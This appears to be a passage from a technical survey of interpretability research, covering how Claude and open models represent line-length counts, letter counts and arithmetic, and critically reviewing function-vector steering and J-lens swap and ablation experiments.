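A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model does not appear to store the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. Ten features from a learned dictionary, similar to SAE features, cover this curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65.

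The model uses these dimensions. Ablating them in an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but not otherwise. The researchers also changed the count by replacing $h$ with $h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$ at the last token, where $\mu_c$ is the average state at count $c$, and making a matching change at the token before it. Doing this only within the six dimensions, in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

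### Why the count lies on a curve

Representing counts along a single direction would use the residual stream inefficiently. To distinguish 150 counts, the vector for the largest would have to be much longer than the vector for the smallest, and normalisation would shrink the differences between long vectors. An attention head also couldn't use this code to compute how much room is left, because its score multiplies the two numbers it compares.

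Suppose a head compares the count $i$ at the current token with the line width $k$ stored at the previous line break. If the model stores both as single numbers, the score is $i\times k$. If it instead stores each as a point on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, and the head's QK circuit rotates the count forward by five characters before comparing, the score is $\cos\big(2^\circ\times(k-i-5)\big)$.

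| Count and width | Characters left | Score with single numbers | Score with points on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 45 and 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 45 and 100 | 55 | 4,500 | −0.17 |
| 95 and 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 |

The product mostly reflects how long the lines are. The rotation gives the highest score to both lines with five characters left, whatever their width. But it gives 0.98 both to a full line and to one with ten characters left, so a single head can't distinguish them.

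Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and called them boundary heads. Each line break holds the width of the line before it, and the QK circuit rotates the curve of character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head responds similarly to 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs distinguish all the values in that range.

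Near its end, the network represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average states and tested it on real text. In 91 per cent of comparisons, it ranked a position with a true line break above one without.

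The heads that produce the count use attention sinks to measure distance, whereas in the previous section attention to a sink mostly meant that a head had nothing to contribute. For the first few tokens of a line, such a head attends only to the previous line break. After that it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the weight on the line break indicates how many tokens have passed. The OV circuit converts this to characters, at about four per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

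The researchers used this account to provoke an error. In listings of code changes, the string "@@" separates the location of a change from the code, so a line count may need to start there. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", and inserting it into the aluminum prompt disrupted the predicted line break even though it did not make the lines longer. Of 180 two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect, and the few with the largest effects were mainly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that received more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the prediction more.

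### What the lens finds in the line-break task

A lens can show the decision at the end of this process because it is an ordinary effect on output tokens: a late feature raises the score of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum". But the J-lens doesn't show the count, since no numbers appear in it while Claude wraps text (see the first section). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports that swapping number directions did not move the line break.

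In the same paper, Claude was told to silently count the characters in each line. At the end of a 40-character line, the J-lens showed "lines" and "length" at earlier layers and "forty" at later ones, with near misses such as "39", "41" and "fifty". The curve and the missing number words come from different Claude models, so using one to explain the other assumes that the later models count in a similar way.

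Other methods had trouble with this task too. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes and patching, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They learned what to look for from the dictionary features, but the features' roles became clear only after tests on synthetic text. A follow-up, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, reports that SAE features in open models also respond to ranges of positions in a line, but that automatically generated labels often miss their role in counting.

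Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

### Counting letters in a word

Smaller models fail at a count that looks easier. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the base models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models gave the three answers about equally often.

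The models' states contained much more accurate information about the count than their answers did. Linear classifiers that read the state at the word's last token identified the count with more than 80 per cent accuracy at most layers, on words absent from their training data. They could do this whether or not the model then answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information seems to be lost before that point.

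Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one:

$$\Delta_p=P(\text{model's answer})-P(\text{correct answer}).$$

On prompts that the model got wrong, this gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP added 4 percentage points, then the last layer's attention heads added about 9 and its MLP about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these models often compute the right count and that late components then suppress it. Patching gives some further support because one head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely when the researchers copied in its output from a run where that answer was correct.

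The lens curves are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only wrong answers. In these cases, the gap between the model's answer and the correct one must end above zero, since the model's answer is by definition the most probable token. The gap would widen in the late layers even if the model only settled on a digit there and had never favoured the correct one. It also widens when the wrong answer gains probability and the correct answer loses none. Plotting the correct digit's score, and comparing these prompts with ones the model got right, could distinguish these possibilities.

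The classifiers show that the count can be recovered at the word, but a trained classifier can recover information that the model never uses. The study's best-supported finding is that the two kinds of reading differ, since a classifier trained to find the count can recover it while the output mostly lacks it.

### Intermediate results in the lens

In the arithmetic example from the first section, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that all three numbers are absent for roughly the first third of the network, then rise in the ranking together. They separate around layer 71, on a scale where 100 is the last layer. The number 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers. Activation patching found causal effects at the same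 depths, so the order in the readout reflects the order of the calculation.

The J-lens can show a calculation unrelated to the text Claude is writing. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven".

These readouts show the result of each step, but not how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. Studies of how models represent numbers address that part of the calculation.

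### Numbers as angles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes a model's state for a number $a$ as

$$h_a=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top},\qquad T=2,5,10,100.$$

The matrix $C$ places these values in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair represents the number as a point on a circle. The point completes one turn every $T$ steps, so its position records the remainder after division by $T$. The circles and the steadily growing first term together form a helix.

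With such a code, adding two numbers means adding their angles. The table works this out for 4 + 17.

| Period | Angle of 4 | Angle of 17 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the result is odd |
| 5 | 288° | 144° | 72° | remainder 1 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 144° | 252° | 36° | the last digit is 1 |
| 100 | 14.4° | 61.2° | 75.6° | the last two digits are 21 |

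The last row would be enough if the model could read angles exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a small error would turn 21 into 20 or 22. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so that circle can determine the last digit, while the circle in the last row gives the approximate size of the number.

Language models seem to divide the work in a similar way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, using slowly varying components. Attention layers mainly compute remainders, such as whether the answer is even or odd, using rapidly varying ones. Models that learned addition from scratch used only the slowly varying components and were less accurate. Starting an untrained model with a pre-trained model's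 token embeddings restored the accuracy.

*Close enough?* (2026) reviews several later results. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix plays a causal role in addition and that the model builds the helix for $a+b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$. Štefánik and colleagues predicted a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer followed the expected waves. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that store a number like 347 as a single token.

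According to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026), Nikankin and colleagues found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many sets of neurons, not with one general algorithm. This finding may be compatible with the account in which models add numbers as angles. A neuron that responds to a certain last digit or a certain range of sizes looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but many such neurons together could carry out the addition of angles.

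Periodic codes don't guarantee a general method of addition either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, training improved the model's representation of remainders, but its exact accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than it had trained on. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that in models trained on addition from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether a periodic code appears. When every number is one token, several strategies work, and the code depends on the optimizer.

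A vocabulary projection might still reveal part of this. A component that writes only "the last digit is 1" should raise the scores of "1", "11", "21" and "31" by similar amounts, provided the unembedding is sensitive to the directions it writes to. The top token would be arbitrary, but the pattern across all number tokens would be easy to recognise. The angles that earlier layers add together need not produce this kind of pattern.

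### Turning a task into a vector

A model can also use an instruction without putting it into words. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model answers "small" without being told to give opposites. Todd and colleagues extracted such tasks as function vectors, directions that make the model perform a task on a prompt without examples. They found the vectors by measuring which attention heads carry the task.

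Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, uses a simpler method with four steps:

1. Write 15 prompts for a task, each with five solved examples followed by a new input.
2. Write 15 more prompts with the same inputs but no examples.
3. Record the residual stream at the last token of every prompt, and subtract the average without examples from the average with them: $\text{FV}_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{examples}}]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{no examples}}]$.
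4. Add this vector to the last token of a new prompt without examples, $h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha\,\text{FV}_\ell$, and let the model continue.

Nadaf tried strengths $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5 at different layers and reported the best result. The experiments cover 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, Spanish translations, plurals and first letters, with eight wordings each. The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

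The vectors usually worked on other wordings of the task as well as the one they came from. In the Llama base model, vectors for plurals reached 85 per cent accuracy on their original wording and 89 per cent on the others. The vectors therefore seem to represent the task more than a particular phrase.

### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Nadaf expected to find cases where the logit lens shows the right answer but steering fails. To look for them, he applied the lens to prompts without examples or steering. A combination of task and model counted as decodable if the answer's first token was among the lens's top ten for more than 10 per cent of inputs at the best layer. It counted as steerable if the steered model was correct more than 10 per cent of the time. The table shows all 72 combinations.

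| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

In one of the ten cases, naming capitals with the Llama base model, steering reached 88 per cent while the lens never exceeded 5.6 per cent. Nadaf concludes that function vectors can steer a model through directions that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

The count of ten against three is less reliable than it looks. Nadaf defines successful steering by the average accuracy over the eight wordings, but the count matches the accuracy of the best wording. The two can differ widely. On the task of naming an object's category with the Llama base model, the best wording reached 40 per cent and the average was 8.5 per cent. Applying the stated definition to the averages listed in the paper gives nine cases against eight. Three of those eight come from a sentiment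 task in which the lens only had to distinguish positive from negative, so passing a 10 per cent threshold means little.

A more basic problem is that the two measurements come from different runs. The lens was applied to a model that had received no examples and no steering, so it may not have been doing the task. In seven of the ten cases, the model's own accuracy was below 10 per cent. At the last layer, where the lens matches the model's prediction, a low score only confirms that the model wasn't going to give the answer. An earlier layer could still contain an answer that is lost in later layers, but we have no particular reason to expect one.

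In the other three cases, which all concern first letters, the unsteered model was correct 17 to 41 per cent of the time, while the lens score was at most 8 per cent. The difference in scoring may explain much of this gap. The accuracy test accepts the right letter anywhere in up to three generated tokens, whereas the lens test counts only the token for the letter without a space before it. A model that writes a space and then "A" could therefore pass the accuracy test and fail the lens test.

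### Reading the steered model

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, which is a fairer comparison. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the lens score for object colours rose from 1 to 92 per cent, and the score for synonyms rose by 61 points. In both of these tasks, which are among the ten cases, the answer became readable once the model was doing the task.

In the Llama base model, by contrast, the lens score for capitals stayed below 8 per cent after steering. Nadaf suggests that function vectors in Llama and Gemma change attention or MLP activity without writing the answer in a readable form. This could be true of the middle layers, but by the last layer a correct next token has to be visible to the lens. The low score may therefore mean that the model often began its answer with another token, which the accuracy test allows because it accepts the capital anywhere in five generated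 tokens. Scoring the same token in both tests would show how much of the difference between their results remains.

### Stronger decoders

Two further checks replace the logit lens with trained decoders. Nadaf's tuned lens rescales and shifts each coordinate of the state separately. By a slightly different count, 14 cases were steerable but not decodable, and this lens made only one of them decodable. But unlike the full tuned lens, it can't mix coordinates, so it couldn't correct even the toy model with swapped coordinates. Nadaf also trained it to reproduce the final state of the unsteered model, so where that model wasn't going to answer correctly, even a perfect tuned lens wouldn't show the correct answer.

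The other decoder is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on the correct answers. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on answers shuffled between inputs. To pass, the decoder had to rank the answer in its top ten for at least 10 per cent of unseen inputs and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. It passed in five of the ten cases. The clearest was first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where it scored 91 per cent against 35 per cent for the control.

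For these five, the unsteered state contains information about the answer. But a network this flexible may have learned part of the task itself, and its success doesn't show that the function vector uses the same information.

Three of the five remaining cases concern the colours of objects. The control already scored 88 to 99 per cent on these, because there are so few colour words that a list of ten covers nearly all of them. The test therefore had almost no room to detect knowledge of an object's colour, so these failures don't show that the knowledge was missing. The other two cases are first letters in the Llama base model and synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. The synonyms became readable after steering.

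### Do function vectors decode to words?

Nadaf's most direct evidence that instructions can be unreadable comes from projecting the function vectors themselves. Even vectors that steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy gave top tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". In every model, on average, at most 3.5 per cent of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct outputs for its task. The first-letter task was a partial exception, since about 82 per cent of the top tokens in the Llama base model were single characters. Most of the 12 tasks concern meaning or grammar, so these are largely failures to decode semantic computation.

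A low share of correct outputs is partly expected. One vector has to work for every country, so it can't favour Paris over Rome. The measure also doesn't count a token that names the task, such as "capital", as correct. The vectors often work best in early layers, around layer 6 of 32 for capitals in the Llama base model, where the logit lens rarely gives readable results for anything. Nadaf's tuned lens barely improved the share, but nobody cited here has tried the J-lens on these vectors.

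Todd and colleagues had found earlier that some function vectors do decode to sensible tokens. The difference may arise because their vectors come from selected attention heads, while Nadaf's subtraction keeps everything that distinguishes a prompt with examples from one without, including its greater length and repeated format. But Todd and colleagues also found that the decoded tokens were "not enough on their own to construct a working function vector", so even a sensible list of words leaves out part of what makes the model carry out the task.

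## Which computations depend on word-aligned directions

Function vectors change what a model does, although a lens can rarely translate them into words. The reverse test is to change only directions that correspond to words and see which behaviours change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues run this test on Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by swapping, splitting and ablating J-lens vectors. They present the J-space as a counterpart of the global workspace, a structure some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in humans, but one can assess the experiments without that comparison.

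### Swapping an unspoken word

In the spider example, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at every position, and Claude's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Neither word appears in the prompt or the answer, so the result suggests that later layers look up the leg count of whichever animal the residual stream represents.

A swap can also change words that come before the one it targets. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens shows "fight" as the planned rhyme, and Claude writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." With "fight" swapped for "light," the line ends in "morning light." Raising the score of "light" would not by itself explain why "coming" became "morning."

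To measure how often such swaps work, the researchers used 50 two-step factual questions and replaced each intermediate with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fit the new intermediate became the top prediction in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps could have succeeded trivially if, for example, the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6", because the swap would then insert the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediates with swapping the answers, at different depths. Swapping the intermediates took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so it seems to act on a step that precedes the answer.

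### One swap, sixteen questions

If several circuits read the same vector for "France", a single swap should change the answers to unrelated questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to prompts about the capital, language and continent. The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question.

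| Category | Swaps that put the fitting answer first |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| Total | 76 of 192 |

Swaps worked better for months than for animals. When a swap failed, Claude usually still gave the correct answer for the original word and ranked the fitting answer for the new word somewhat lower. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* (2026) rightly describes the original result as evidence that different operations reuse a concept, but not as evidence that the concept fully controls the answer.

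The failures were concentrated where the original word's vector was weak before any intervention. These vectors were strongest for countries and weakest for number words. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may calculate with small integers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number tokens. Other arithmetic experiments show that both computed results and operations can lie at least partly along J-lens vectors.

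### A sum that is only partly in words

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the sum "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", for which the normal answer is 49, and swapped one quantity at a time over the upper half of the model's layers.

| Swap | Answer that would follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top prediction |
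| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| 7 for another number | depends on the number | more likely, but 49 stays first |
| 4 or 17 for another number | depends on the number | almost none |

The swaps in the first two rows insert the same number but produce different answers, so later layers continue the calculation from whichever step the swap changed. The researchers' diagram of the computation includes "doubled" but not the multiplier 2 as a separate item, so the model seems to have merged the number and the operation into one word-like step.

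The first addition, 4 + 17 = 21, works differently. Its result lies along a J-lens vector, but changing 4 or 17 along their J-lens vectors has no effect, so Claude apparently adds them in another format. A single short calculation can therefore use word-aligned directions in some steps and not in others, so "arithmetic" is too broad a category for deciding whether a computation depends on them.

### The same information in two kinds of task

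Differences between tasks may only reflect differences in the information they use, so Gurnee and colleagues kept the information the same and changed the question. They expected routine text processing to be automatic, meaning that it runs without the J-space. They expected explicit reports and inferences in new combinations, which they call flexible, to need the J-space.

In the first experiment, Claude read a short passage whose language was obvious but never named. The researchers then swapped the vectors for two language names across the tokens of the question. This is what happened with a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

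| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, with a French sentence inserted, changes language | Yes | Yes |

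Across eight passages, reports and inferences followed the swap in essentially every trial, while continuation and detection of a foreign sentence barely changed. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so the readout alone would have wrongly suggested that continuation depended on it.

The swap covered the question but not the passage's Spanish words, so Claude could still attend to those words both when it continued the text and when it named the language. When naming the language, it followed the swapped vector instead. The experiment therefore shows that the tasks draw on different sources, but it doesn't identify the source that keeps the continuation in Spanish.

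The second experiment used the number of characters in a line. Claude saw a passage with a fixed line width and had to continue it, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of the word for that length. The swap replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Positions with numbers in the lens, in one passage | Before the swap | After the swap |
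|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the same line width | 0 | breaks at about the right column | same line break |
| State the length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | more than 20 | F | S |

The pattern held across 11 passages. Numbers appeared most often in the last task, where Claude needs a number for a further step but never writes it.

The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than the unchanged Spanish, because swapping the amounts of two vectors changes little if neither is noticeably present. The result confirms that the line break doesn't use number words, but the empty readout had already suggested this. The evidence for what it does use is the counting curve in the previous section, which researchers found in a different Claude model.

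### When a word matters only for avoiding it

A third comparison shows that a single J-lens vector can matter for one instruction and not for another. One prompt mentions a trip with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and a climb up a well-known iron tower, which implies France without naming it. Claude had to name either the country described or a different one, depending on the instruction. Gurnee and colleagues chose 63 prompts of this kind on which Claude reliably did both, then ablated the implied word's vector.

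At late layers (75 to 92 out of 100), the ablation made Claude less likely to say the word, whether it was instructed to name the word or avoid it. At earlier layers (38 to 54), the ablation hardly affected naming, but Claude failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Suppressing another word from the same category by an equal amount increased these failures much less. Later layers therefore seem to use the early vector to determine which answer to rule out, a role that can't be inferred from the vector's label.

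The distance between related words may matter too. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a preliminary experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. The experiment used sequences whose first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Ablating the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when many other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. An induction head could handle the adjacent case by matching tokens, which may be why the ablation didn't impair it.

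### Removing the ten strongest directions

The swaps test one word at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a band of layers. They left in place the vectors for any tokens among the ten most likely next tokens in an ordinary run, because removing those would simply stop Claude from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

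Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It had much less effect on most next-token predictions in ordinary text. Where it did change them, Claude often remained fluent but lost information it had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as a reference.

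| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Close to normal, even with heavy ablation | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), finding the odd one out, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), classifying sentiment, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable) |
| Well below Haiku 4.5 without ablation | two-step questions, TriviaQA (general knowledge), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
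| Much less damage with written reasoning than without | GSM8K (mathematical word problems), tested both ways |

Being semantic doesn't determine whether a computation depends on word-aligned directions. Without those directions, models can still classify sentiment, which depends on meaning, but their ability to decode a Caesar cipher collapses, although that task involves shifting each letter by a fixed number of places regardless of meaning.

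Gurnee and colleagues conclude that after the ablation, Claude can still parse, classify and extract text, but can no longer assemble an abstract description of the context and generate text from it. Another possible explanation is the answer format. In most of the tasks that survive, Claude chooses from a few labels or options or copies part of the prompt, while the tasks that collapse require words the prompt doesn't supply. The ablation spares words about to come next, but it can remove a word Claude is preparing to use several tokens later. Testing the same trivia questions with and without answer options would help separate the two explanations.

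The results for word problems fit the idea that writing down an intermediate result can replace storing it internally. If Claude has to answer at once, it must keep each partial result in its activations until the next step uses it. If it writes "21" along the way, later positions can attend to that token, so removing the internal copy matters less.

The design of the ablation may add to this protection. When Claude is about to write "21", the ablation doesn't remove that token at that position because it is a likely next token. When Claude solves the problem silently, "21" is not a likely next token, so the ablation can remove it. The gap between the two conditions therefore doesn't measure only how much the written text helps.

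### Are the results built into the lens?

J-lens vectors are derived from the model's output, so we would expect changing them to affect that output. In the invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long make a similar argument about the finding that many parts of the network respond strongly to these vectors. The lens may simply pick out influential directions, even if each direction works in its own way. They still consider the paper's central findings significant, because nobody could have predicted the whole set of effects from the lens's definition.

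The objection is strongest for experiments on what the model reports. When Gurnee and colleagues ask Claude to think of a sport and then name it, replacing the vector for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changes the answer to "rugby". But the "rugby" vector is a direction that promotes the word "rugby", and the researchers concede that some relationship between the lens and the model's reports follows from how the lens is constructed.

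The explanation that a swap just makes Claude more likely to say the new word is weaker where the answer differs from that word. In one prompt, Claude has to choose between A and B. It is told that its last choice, A, made it either happy, in which case it should repeat the choice, or sad, in which case it should switch. The lens shows words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and swapping either strategy for the other reverses Claude's choice. A general tendency to say "switch" doesn't explain why Claude writes "B". In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, singles out this example as one he has no good alternative explanation for.

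The most direct reply uses representations that the researchers built without the lens. For each of 90 two-step questions, the procedure was as follows:

1. Collect other prompts that imply the same intermediate, such as China, through different clues and ask different questions about it.
2. Average the model's activations over these prompts and subtract the average over all intermediates. The result is a probe for "China".
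3. Approximate the probe by a sum of 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. This is its J-space part, and whatever is left is the remainder.
4. Swap the intermediate for another one along either part, and check whether the answer changes to fit.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probes | 61% |
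| The remainder of the probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part of the original concept held in place | 6% |

The J-space part contains only a small share of the probe's variance but has more than twice the effect of the remainder. The last row shows a test of whether the remainder works through the J-space. A change outside the J-space could lead later layers to compute the new concept and write it along the relevant J-lens vectors. Holding the amounts of those vectors at their original values prevents this and removes most of the remainder's effect.

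The remainder of a real probe could have accounted for most of the effect, as the previous-token tag does in the toy model. That tag lies entirely in directions that the lens doesn't show, yet removing it reverses the prediction.

However, the lens still determines how the probe is divided. One part contains the directions with a consistent effect on the output, and the other contains everything else, so we should expect the first part to have the larger effect for its size. The table therefore doesn't show that alignment with words is what matters. A stricter test would use directions that affect later layers just as strongly but spread their influence over many unrelated tokens. If swapping along those worked equally well, influence on the output would be enough to explain the result.

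The 6 per cent figure comes from a test in which the researchers held the J-space part of the original concept in place rather than removing it, so the model received "China" in one format and the new country in the other. The result shows that the J-space part usually prevails when the two conflict, but not how well the remainder would work if nothing contradicted it.

The same method showed a larger difference between the J-space part of a concept vector and the remainder when applied to reports. The researchers took concept vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about" a concept, split them into these two parts, and made every change the same size. The new word entered the top five predictions in 88 per cent of trials with its J-lens vector, 59 per cent with the J-space part and 5 per cent with the remainder. When they held the J-space part fixed, the remainder's rate fell to zero.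 The construction of the lens helps most in this setting because the measured outcome is the word that the vector promotes.

Together, the timing of the swaps, the two different answers from inserting 63, and the choice between A and B make a purely circular account implausible and show that later layers compute with these directions. The split probes also show that the directions have a disproportionate effect, but they don't show that the directions' connection to words is the reason.

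Butlin and colleagues also raise the possibility that the J-space is a collection of useful directions without a common mechanism. Some directions could serve arithmetic and others creative writing, with little influence on each other. The swaps would still work in that case. The paper gives some evidence of a common mechanism, including the relay heads described earlier, but Butlin and colleagues find it inconclusive.

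### What other models show

Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, fitting their J-lens on 25 short prompts. They reproduced the readout of the intermediate and the effect of swapping it on questions in other languages. They also count their tests with misspelled words as a success. Swaps had a weak positive effect on reports. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says could be due to a weaker model or mistakes in the replication.

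On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate worked in Qwen, but swapping the answer always worked better. The model may represent both France and Paris partly through a general direction for French things. It could then reach "Paris" by combining that direction with one for capital cities, without first identifying France. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and contained too many pairs of this kind. He finds the shared-direction explanation unlikely for Claude because swapping the intermediate takes effect earlier there. The Qwen result shows that a successful swap is not enough to establish a two-step computation.

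Hugging Face also found the unspoken "spider" in a small model, the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the J-lens's top token at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Hugging Face didn't intervene on the word in Gemma, so this result reproduces the readout but doesn't show whether the word affects the answer.

The evidence for the distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is weaker. In *JLence*, a code repository with a reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, swapping France for China changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. In Gemma-2-9b, the probability of "Paris" fell from 0.45, and "Beijing" rose to 0.42. But "Beijing" also reached 0.72 on a question about Germany, so the swap had apparently replaced something like "European country" rather than France. In the 7-billion-parameter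 Qwen model, the answer about Germany didn't change.

The language swap in *JLence* changed the named language from Spanish to French, as it did in Claude, but it also turned the continuation into fluent French. In Gemma-2-9b, agreement with the original continuation fell from 100 to 24 per cent. The Claude experiment's central contrast, between naming a language and writing in it, therefore did not hold in these models. The result could depend on where the swap is applied. Gurnee and colleagues applied it only to the question, and a swap that also covers the passage or the new text would disturb more of what the continuation relies on.

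*JLence* also removed a fixed set of 40 main J-lens directions from Gemma-2-9b and compared the damage with that from an equally large random set:

| Abilities | Loss after removing J-lens directions | Loss after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

The repository reports this as a failure to reproduce selectivity, because reasoning suffered about equally in both cases. The second row can be read more favourably, because removing J-lens directions hurt reasoning about twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random directions hurt automatic abilities somewhat more than reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues would predict this pattern, but it comes from a single comparison. The experiment also removed a fixed set of directions rather than the J-space, whose active words change from one position to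 the next.

A version that chose the active directions for each input was closer to the original. In the two Qwen models, it left reasoning intact or improved it, partly because it suppressed a habit of answering with a blank line to fill in. Random ablation did at least as much damage. *JLence* attributes the difference from Claude to scale, which is possible, but experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters can't confirm it. Nanda's replication on the 27-billion-parameter model doesn't include the paired tasks or the broad ablation. There is therefore evidence from models other than Claude that word-aligned directions can carry intermediate results, but little that routine processing can do without them.

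### Is "automatic" an explanation?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic computation in a language model as computation that doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks survive ablation of the J-space would then be true by definition. The claim explains something only if we can tell which tasks are automatic before ablating anything.

The paired experiments come closest to this, since the researchers chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear in advance. The broad ablation is harder to reconcile with a simple rule. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, yet performance collapses on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. Performance survives on MMLU, which also requires knowledge and sometimes reasoning. Detecting a foreign sentence in a passage requires a comparison and an explicit answer, yet the model can still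 do it after a swap that changes which language it names. A reader can call each of these tasks automatic or flexible after seeing the result, but could easily guess wrong beforehand.

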